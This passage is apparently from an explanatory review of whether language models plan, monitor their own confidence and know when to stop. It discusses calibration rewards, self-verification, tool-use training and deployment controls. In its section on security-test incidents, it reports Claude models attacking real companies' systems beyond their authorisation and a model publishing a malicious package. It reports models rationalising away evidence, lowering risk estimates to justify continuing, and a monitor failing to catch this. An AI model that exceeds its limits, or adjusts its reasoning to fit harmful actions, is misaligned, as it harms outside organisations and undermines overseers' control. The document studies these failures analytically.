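LeCun's proposed replacement for language models would work much as a person does when they deliberately plan a trip, comparing routes, keeping the destination in mind and changing the plan if a train is cancelled. One part predicts the results of an imagined series of actions, another scores those results against a goal, and a search procedure looks for the series with the best score. In his example, the system would break down a journey from an office in New York to Paris into steps such as reaching the airport and finding a taxi.

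The latent planning that researchers have measured involves much less. Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" and "habit" available at the same time, but the experiment doesn't show that it predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one. Nainani and colleagues found two candidates competing in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which had no instruction tuning. While writing the tetrahedral formula, the model had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the right one.

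Written reasoning spreads a model's work over many tokens, so the model can write out several options, compare them and return to the original goal. This can partly answer LeCun's objection that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps for each token, too few for real planning. An agent loop adds the real result of each action, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own prediction. If a test fails or a checker rejects a step, the model can go back and try something else. The compounding-error calculation leaves out this kind of repair.

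In his 2024 slides, LeCun wrote that language models were not good at mathematics or at using search engines and calculators. Models have since become good at school mathematics, and they call tools routinely, though not always wisely. Pochinkov and colleagues note that models can carry out longer and longer tasks. This is hard to explain if errors can't be repaired. A model that generated 100,000 tokens per task and succeeded half the time could then make only about seven errors per million tokens. It seems more likely that models make mistakes more often than that and repair many of them.

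Tests of written plans have been less favourable. Maar and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 to 2025 that found language models had limited ability to plan explicitly. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

A model may also choose an option before it writes out a comparison. Maar and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The suggested answer must have influenced the reasoning from the start, so a latent plan shaped what looked like deliberation.

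### Whether a plan is worth pursuing

Good planners sometimes reconsider whether a plan is worth continuing, but the experiments on latent planning can't show whether models do this. Each experiment sets a target, such as a rhyme or a working program, and measures whether the model writes towards it, so a model that abandoned the target would be counted as failing to plan.

A few results show models following a poor plan to its end. After Anthropic's researchers added the "green" feature, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "There once was a bot named Claude" with "who tried to be helpful and green". The model wrote towards this target even though it spoiled the rhyme. In another of Nainani and colleagues' tasks, the base version of Gemma 2 2B had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. It planned towards the word "max", never sorted the digits and failed. But the researchers imposed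 the first target, and the second failure comes from a small model without written reasoning, so neither result establishes what a current reasoning model would do with a bad plan of its own.

To show that a model reconsiders its plans, researchers would have to find a representation of how well a plan is likely to turn out, as well as one of the plan's target. They could then lower the predicted value partway through a task and see whether the model changed course. None of these studies looked for a representation of how well the plan would turn out. It would matter in cases like the nurse's question, where a model could plan every word of "210 milligrams" in advance and multiply correctly without ever representing that it should have looked up the rate first.

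## Experiments that train or build in self-monitoring

Researchers have tried three ways to improve self-monitoring. The first changes the training reward so that it is higher when the model assesses itself accurately. The second trains the model to imitate written examples of self-assessment. The third leaves the model unchanged and adds outside code that chooses the next step based on the model's confidence.

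Any of these methods can raise a model's score without giving it knowledge of its own limits. A model trained on one set of questions may only learn which kinds are usually hard, or how often they require a tool. Testing it on new subjects helps distinguish these learned patterns from self-assessment.

### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer and subtracted its Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

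c − (q − c)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest on average by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, while reporting 1 or 0.4 scores 0.40. A model that reports p accurately scores p² on average, which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

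The reward needs the point for being right as well as the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. A logarithmic penalty also favors reporting true confidence, but it can outweigh the point for being right. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, reported honestly, would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. In a guessing game with little information, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer almost every time, while one trained with the Brier score guessed right 34 percent of the time. On ordinary questions, training with the logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse.

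In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They also tested it on six other datasets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
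|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90 percent, so its ratings were useless. Training with the combined reward made the ratings informative and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. On new subjects, these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but they were much less well calibrated.

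Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model could have learned to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. That requires careful reading but no self-knowledge. This shortcut can't explain the results in the table, because the HotpotQA test included both paragraphs and the other test sets don't depend on supplied paragraphs.

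The results for two other models are less convincing. With the combined reward, OLMo 2 7B had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 when trained only for correctness, but its AUROC was only 0.58. Its Brier score was 0.24, the same as if it had stated 61 percent confidence, its average accuracy, in every answer. Qwen3-8B's score of 0.28 was worse than this baseline. On HotpotQA, these two models seem to have learned mainly to be less confident overall. Their AUROCs on the other sets were higher, at 0.65 and 0.71, so they probably also learned to some extent to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

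The trained models also wrote an analysis of their doubts before rating their confidence, but the reward appears to matter more than this analysis. Asking the version of Qwen2.5-7B rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its calibration error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The version trained with the combined reward reached 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also trained the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's analyses of 500 solutions before using the reward in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 on mathematics and from 0.60 to 0.66 on other subjects, but accuracy on those other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to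 49.8 percent, so most of the loss came from this error, which the model had learned from the mathematics problems.

### Consistency and accuracy

A model trained to predict its own accuracy could learn how often it gets certain kinds of question right, or it could learn to detect how settled its answer is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The five datasets were two sets of science questions and two of arithmetic problems, in each case one with four options and one with ten, and a set of medical exam questions with four options. The researchers kept whole topics out of training. For example, the medical training questions included pharmacology and surgery,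 and the test questions included ophthalmology.

On the held-out topics, the trained predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. When the untrained models stated a percentage, the correlation was 0.04. Some of this difference may come from the different methods, since the researchers used a probe to read the trained predictions from hidden states.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

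1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. It usually rises with accuracy, but a model that reliably picks the same wrong option has high consistency and an accuracy near zero. The last column below is the predictions' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a negative number means the predictions followed consistency more closely.

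| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | Held-out topics from the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Science or medicine | All five test sets | −0.13 |

On the medical questions, for instance, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and at 0.81 with their accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its chances of being right on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option.

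The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability transferred to every subject. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions and similar ones. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses its own internal state, and tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer questions. When they moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, the predictions still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The consistency signal therefore isn't just a copy of the final answer probabilities.

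They conclude that the signal a model uses depends on how similar a question is to its training questions. That fits the data, but arithmetic questions are also unusual because their difficulty is visible. A model can learn from the number of digits that it tends to fail at long multiplications, while nothing in the wording of a medical question shows that the model has learned a false fact. Similarity and visible difficulty both favour arithmetic here, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

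This distinction may also explain the results of the combined reward. If the trained confidence mostly followed consistency, it would rank answers reasonably well in any subject. But the share of consistent answers that are right would vary by subject, which would make the confidence less well calibrated.

It also suggests a limit to this kind of training. A model that always recalls 25 milligrams per kilogram instead of the correct 15 gives consistent answers, so training it on other subjects would probably leave it confident in the wrong dose. Training on similar dosing questions might lower its confidence, but mainly by teaching it how often it gets such questions wrong.

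### Training a model to judge its own solutions

Another approach is to train models to find their own mistakes. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which used reinforcement learning to train a model to improve its first answer in a second attempt, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models attempt mathematics problems and rewarded them only for judging correctly whether their own solutions were right, not for solving the problems. A program marked the answers, and the researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that a model could not earn most of the rewards by always giving the same verdict.

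They compared this with ordinary training, which rewarded the same models for solving the problems. The table shows each model's average accuracy and answer length on six mathematics tests, and how often it correctly judged another model's solutions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Trained to | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
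| 1.5B | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their own answers were much shorter. The similar success rates are less surprising for the smallest model, because training it to solve problems had not helped much. On one test, the majority vote over several of its answers was right 52.2 percent of the time before either kind of training, 54.2 percent after training to solve and 55.2 percent after training to judge.

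The 7B model did lose accuracy on some tests. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, it solved 11.7 percent of the problems after training to judge and 18.1 percent after training to solve. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better-timed checks. But training to solve problems may lengthen a model's reasoning while training to judge doesn't, in which case the shorter answers would be weak evidence about checking. Alternating between the two gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3 percent.

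Chen and colleagues tested error detection more directly by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to judge reached the right answer from these openings more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve. However, planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own.

The voting results give some evidence of how well the model recognizes its own errors. When the 1.5B model's judgments of its answers counted in the vote, its accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three tests and stayed the same on a fourth. Counting the judgments of the version trained to solve problems lowered its accuracy on two of the four tests, by 1.2 and 2.2 points. The gains are small, and the largest, 3.4 points, amounts to one problem out of 30. All the training and testing used mathematics, so the results don't show whether these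 models would check a medical fact any better.

### Teaching models when to use tools

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to train models on examples of when to use a tool. GPT-4o divided each of about 3,000 questions into steps, labelled each step as needing a tool or not, and wrote a reason. Five Llama and Mistral models were then trained to imitate these solutions. The table compares models trained this way with models that could use the tools freely but lacked this training. The first two tests resemble the training questions, while GSM8K and MINTQA were not part of the training data. FreshQA has questions about facts that change over time, and MINTQA has questions about new or obscure facts.

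| Model and test | Accuracy without tools | Untrained: calls per question | Untrained: accuracy | Trained: calls per question | Trained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 53.0% | 1.93 | 51.0% | 0.88 | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FreshQA | 26.0% | 2.05 | 56.0% | 1.05 | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.3% | 2.53 | 83.2% | 0.76 | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MINTQA | 12.4% | 4.03 | 16.5% | 1.06 | 29.9% |
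| Mistral Small 24B, MATH | 72.3% | 1.55 | 76.0% | 0.79 | 69.8% |

Training cut Llama's calls by about half or more on all four tests without lowering its accuracy. The improvement on MINTQA is large but uncertain, because the percentages suggest that the test had only 97 questions. Training halved Mistral Small's calls but lowered its accuracy on MATH by 6 points.

These results don't show that the models learned their own limits. The labels marked the steps that GPT-4o judged to need a tool, and they were the same for a model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 70 billion. Qian and colleagues also kept only questions that mixed steps needing a tool with steps that didn't, so every training question included at least one call. A model could have learned to make about one call per question, and on the factual tests the trained models did almost exactly that. One call suits a question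 about recent facts, but on GSM8K, Llama still made 0.76 calls per problem although it could solve 82 percent of the problems without tools.

A reward that penalizes tool calls can adapt to the model being trained, because it depends on whether that model gets the right answer with fewer calls. Zeng and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, which greatly reduced calls with little change in accuracy. But those averages would look much the same whether the model had learned which problems it could solve alone or had just become less likely to call the tool in general. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing the drop in calls on problems the model can solve alone with the drop on other problems, then repeating the comparison in a subject not used in training.

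### Leaving the decision to outside code

Outside code can use a model's self-assessment without changing the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, built an early system of this kind, called MeCo. The model first outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether it needs a tool. A probe then computes a score from the hidden state at that word, and a program makes the final decision by comparing the score with a threshold set separately for each word.

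On Metatool, a set of 1,040 requests, MeCo raised the share of correct decisions from 58.3 to 74.0 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 68.8 to 79.6 percent for Llama 3 70B. The gains fell to 3.1 and 0.8 points when the prompt included reasons for using tools and five examples. On a test of when to search for information, MeCo raised Llama 3 8B from 63 to 76 percent, but a threshold on the probability of "Yes" gave 75 percent without a probe. That test paired recent news with common facts such as the Earth's orbit around the Sun, so a model could do well by recognising the type of question. Li and colleagues scored only the decision whether to use a tool, so the results don't show how MeCo affected the final answers.

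They also trained the models on 4,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. This raised Llama 3 8B's score on Metatool from 58.3 to 80.8 percent, a larger gain than MeCo's. But the same training lowered its score from 80.3 to 61.0 percent on a new test, in which the model read a description of one available tool and had to decide whether to use it.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* applies the same idea to reasoning effort. Nine models rated their confidence before and after solving 100 problems. Higher ratings generally went with higher accuracy but had no consistent relationship with how much reasoning the models wrote. Anthropic's models often wrote less when their confidence was high, while several open models wrote more.

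This pattern alone doesn't show that the models used their effort badly, because extra reasoning is wasted on a problem that is too hard to solve. The researchers therefore built a harness, a program that runs the model and controls when it tries again. After each attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small classifier uses the two confidence ratings to either accept the answer or trigger another attempt, up to four in total. Each new attempt includes the earlier answers and the model's reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model to repeat its mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model picks the best one.

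The researchers tested the harness on 1,859 questions covering expert science, programming and problems with images.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Critique and revision | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, model picks the best | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

Compared with a single attempt, the harness cost about $5.70 in computation for each additional right answer. Critique and revision cost about $4 per additional right answer but produced half as many.

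Most of the gain came from problems on which Sonnet had given its first answer a low rating. Accuracy on these rose from 16 to 42 percent, while accuracy on problems with high ratings fell slightly, from 67 to 64 percent. The ratings could have partly identified where extra effort would help just by separating kinds of task, since Sonnet solved 95 percent of the easy programming problems but only 25 percent of those that involved counting objects in images.

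It is less certain that the gain depends on using confidence to choose which problems to retry. On a sample of 100 questions, Sonnet got 44 percent right with one attempt, 47 percent with the harness, and 45.7 percent when a program assigned the same number of retries at random. The harness result had a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the sample was too small to detect differences this small. Confidence did help identify answers worth accepting. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when it stopped at random. Another reason the retries may have helped is that they included the model's doubts about its earlier answers.

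Of the nine models, only Sonnet gave ratings that passed all the researchers' tests of discrimination and calibration, and they ran the full harness only on Sonnet. Calibration may matter less than these tests suggest, because a classifier fitted to marked examples can correct for ratings that are too high. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings were far too high, but had AUROCs of 0.82 before answering and 0.74 after.

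This harness can only accept an answer or ask for another attempt. When a model misremembers a dose, low confidence would help only if the harness could look up the correct dose.

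## Observations of systems in use

Observations of systems in use show models working with real tools on tasks that people wanted done, where a mistake can harm someone. Unlike in an experiment, researchers usually don't know the right answers, have no comparison group, and can't ask the same question again under different conditions. The developer often holds the only full records and chooses which cases to publish. We can't tell from a striking incident alone whether it is typical or a fluke.

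### Agents that stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could examine only single calls in the API sample. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read the material themselves, so Claude classified it.

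In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic suggests that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

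The pattern is weak evidence of self-assessment because a complicated task leaves more for the user to decide, so even an agent with no estimate of its own ability would have more questions to ask. The reasons for stopping add a little evidence, although Claude assigned these too.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
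| To find out how a test or diagnosis had gone | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To ask what a vague request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next part themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A missing password stops any agent, whether or not it monitors itself. The 13 percent of stops that concerned vague requests are more like the case of the nurse who asks her question without mentioning the child's kidney function. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply information or corrections it had not asked for. In some of these cases, Claude probably should have stopped by itself.

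How much this matters depends on how closely people watch. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to intervening when something looked wrong, which leaves more early decisions to the agent.

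On the public service, only 0.8 percent of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Comparing how often agents paused before irreversible and reversible actions would better measure their sensitivity to stakes. Nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can test the code by running it, so the figures may not carry over to medicine or law. The figures also date from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models.

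### Who sets the reasoning effort

Products also control how much a model reasons before it answers, and the model may have no part in the decision. In OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models, the developer sets the reasoning level to low, medium or high in the instructions at the start of the conversation.

According to OpenAI's launch announcement in August 2025, GPT-5 used a separate router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router based its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it partly on how often users switched models and on measured correctness.

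Anthropic introduced "adaptive thinking" alongside Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, giving the model more control over its reasoning. The developer picks an effort level, and within that level the model decides whether to write out reasoning and how much.

Each arrangement relies on different information. The nurse knows that the patient is a child, but she can't tell how hard the question is for the model. A router can learn which kinds of question tend to need more work, though this is knowledge of difficulty rather than self-knowledge. Only the model could use a sign that it has not recalled the rate properly, and the experiments on confidence did not settle whether it does. In all three arrangements, longer reasoning is unlikely to correct a wrong rate, because unaided revision rarely fixes an error of memory.

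### Real targets taken for simulated ones

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards that come with released products.

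People therefore made the first mistakes. But an action that is harmless in a simulation can do serious damage on the real internet, so the models needed to judge which one they were in and how bad a mistaken judgment would be.

Anthropic first reported three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). It treated them mainly as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic acknowledges there that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

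The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as an elaborate simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions.

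These two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real and nobody asked the original. The original had also been told that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt the first few signs but a much weaker one to dismiss hundreds of them.

A second experiment gives better evidence of what went wrong. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the environment was real, and let the model continue. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the added signs changed the model's monitoring but barely affected its control. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on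 the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns.

In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent. Suppose continuing gains 1 point if the target is simulated and loses λ points if it is real. Continuing is then worthwhile only if

0.95 − 0.05λ ≥ 0, or λ ≤ 19

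Breaking into an uninvolved company is surely more than 19 times as bad as failing an exercise, so a 5 percent chance of such a break-in was reason enough to stop. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 percent or less. It appears to have adjusted the estimate to fit what it was already doing, instead of using it to decide what to do. In cases where the model had admitted some possible harm and was asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7 percent of the time.

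The effect of reminders faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the message came last in its context, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the message.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it because the company had the same name as the fictional one. It was much less likely to proceed when clues were added that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model did test at length whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It eventually recognised a company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

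Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a July passage in which Anthropic singled out this kind of stop as what it most wanted to see, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Reruns from that point showed that the caution was justified. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of them, so anyone with only the original record would have mistaken a rare outcome for good judgement.

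The research model behaved much better when it was allowed to end its task. In the original run, its target had shut down partway through, so it could not complete the task. Anthropic reran the model from around that point with an added instruction that it could stop without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it gave up within four turns every time. The option to abstain seems to have mattered more here than a better estimate of the situation would have.

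All the reruns have limits. Another Claude model simulated some of the tool results, other models did most of the grading, and a rerun that starts partway through carries over the earlier behaviour. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe, but most of those transcripts would not have combined open internet access with an instruction to attack something, so the scan can't establish how often a model would misjudge that situation.

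Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online without having been given a false instruction. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. In a simulated copy of the first Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

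Anthropic also tried out a monitor, a separate model that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### Checks by outside software

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a small program can check each step against fixed logical rules. If the program accepts a proof, the statement being proved follows from the definitions and axioms, however confident or careless the system that wrote it was. A model can therefore make many failed attempts, and the program rejects them.

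Mathematicians now rely on proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check, for results that AI systems produce faster than people can read them. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a complete Lean version the next day, according to Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the mathematician Henry Yuen presumed that an AI proof of a problem he had worked on was correct, partly because it had a Lean version, but he expected to need time to understand it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the work of understanding them.

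The checker also can't determine whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) later reported that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (about 13 percent) did not state the theorem their paper claimed. The checker could not detect these mismatches because each file was a valid proof of some statement.

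Comparing statements is much less work than reading proofs. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long. In OpenAI's release, the formal statement of a related result about the zeta function is nine lines, short enough for a person to read. It uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which, as Leech and colleagues point out, leaves little room for a trick.

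Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass data to the libraries. They establish that each program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. This is a far stronger guarantee than ordinary testing provides, since testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, but a library can meet it and still return a wrong result.

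Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, the formal description of what the program is supposed to do. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to dispute. For example, Claude could prove that a program for calculating antibiotic doses correctly multiplies the stored rate by the child's weight for every possible weight. If the stored rate were 25 milligrams per kilogram instead of the correct 15, and the specification contained the same error, the proof would still succeed and every dose would be too high.

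### Stakes set by the deployer

A deployer can also limit how much depends on the system's judgement. For example, a clinic might let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and gels. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

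The short list keeps λ low in the scoring rule, because the worst mistake with a skin cream is usually less serious than one with a child's antibiotic. The system doesn't have to infer the stakes from the conversation. The staged review then measures accuracy independently, which a model's own confidence can't do. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate would probably be below 3 percent. After 500 cases without errors, that limit would fall to about 0.6 percent. This assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

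The review becomes less strict as more patients are treated, regardless of the system's confidence in a particular case. Once the weekly samples begin, most patients depend on the system to detect when a rash isn't acne or when they need a drug that isn't on the list, and to refer them to a doctor.
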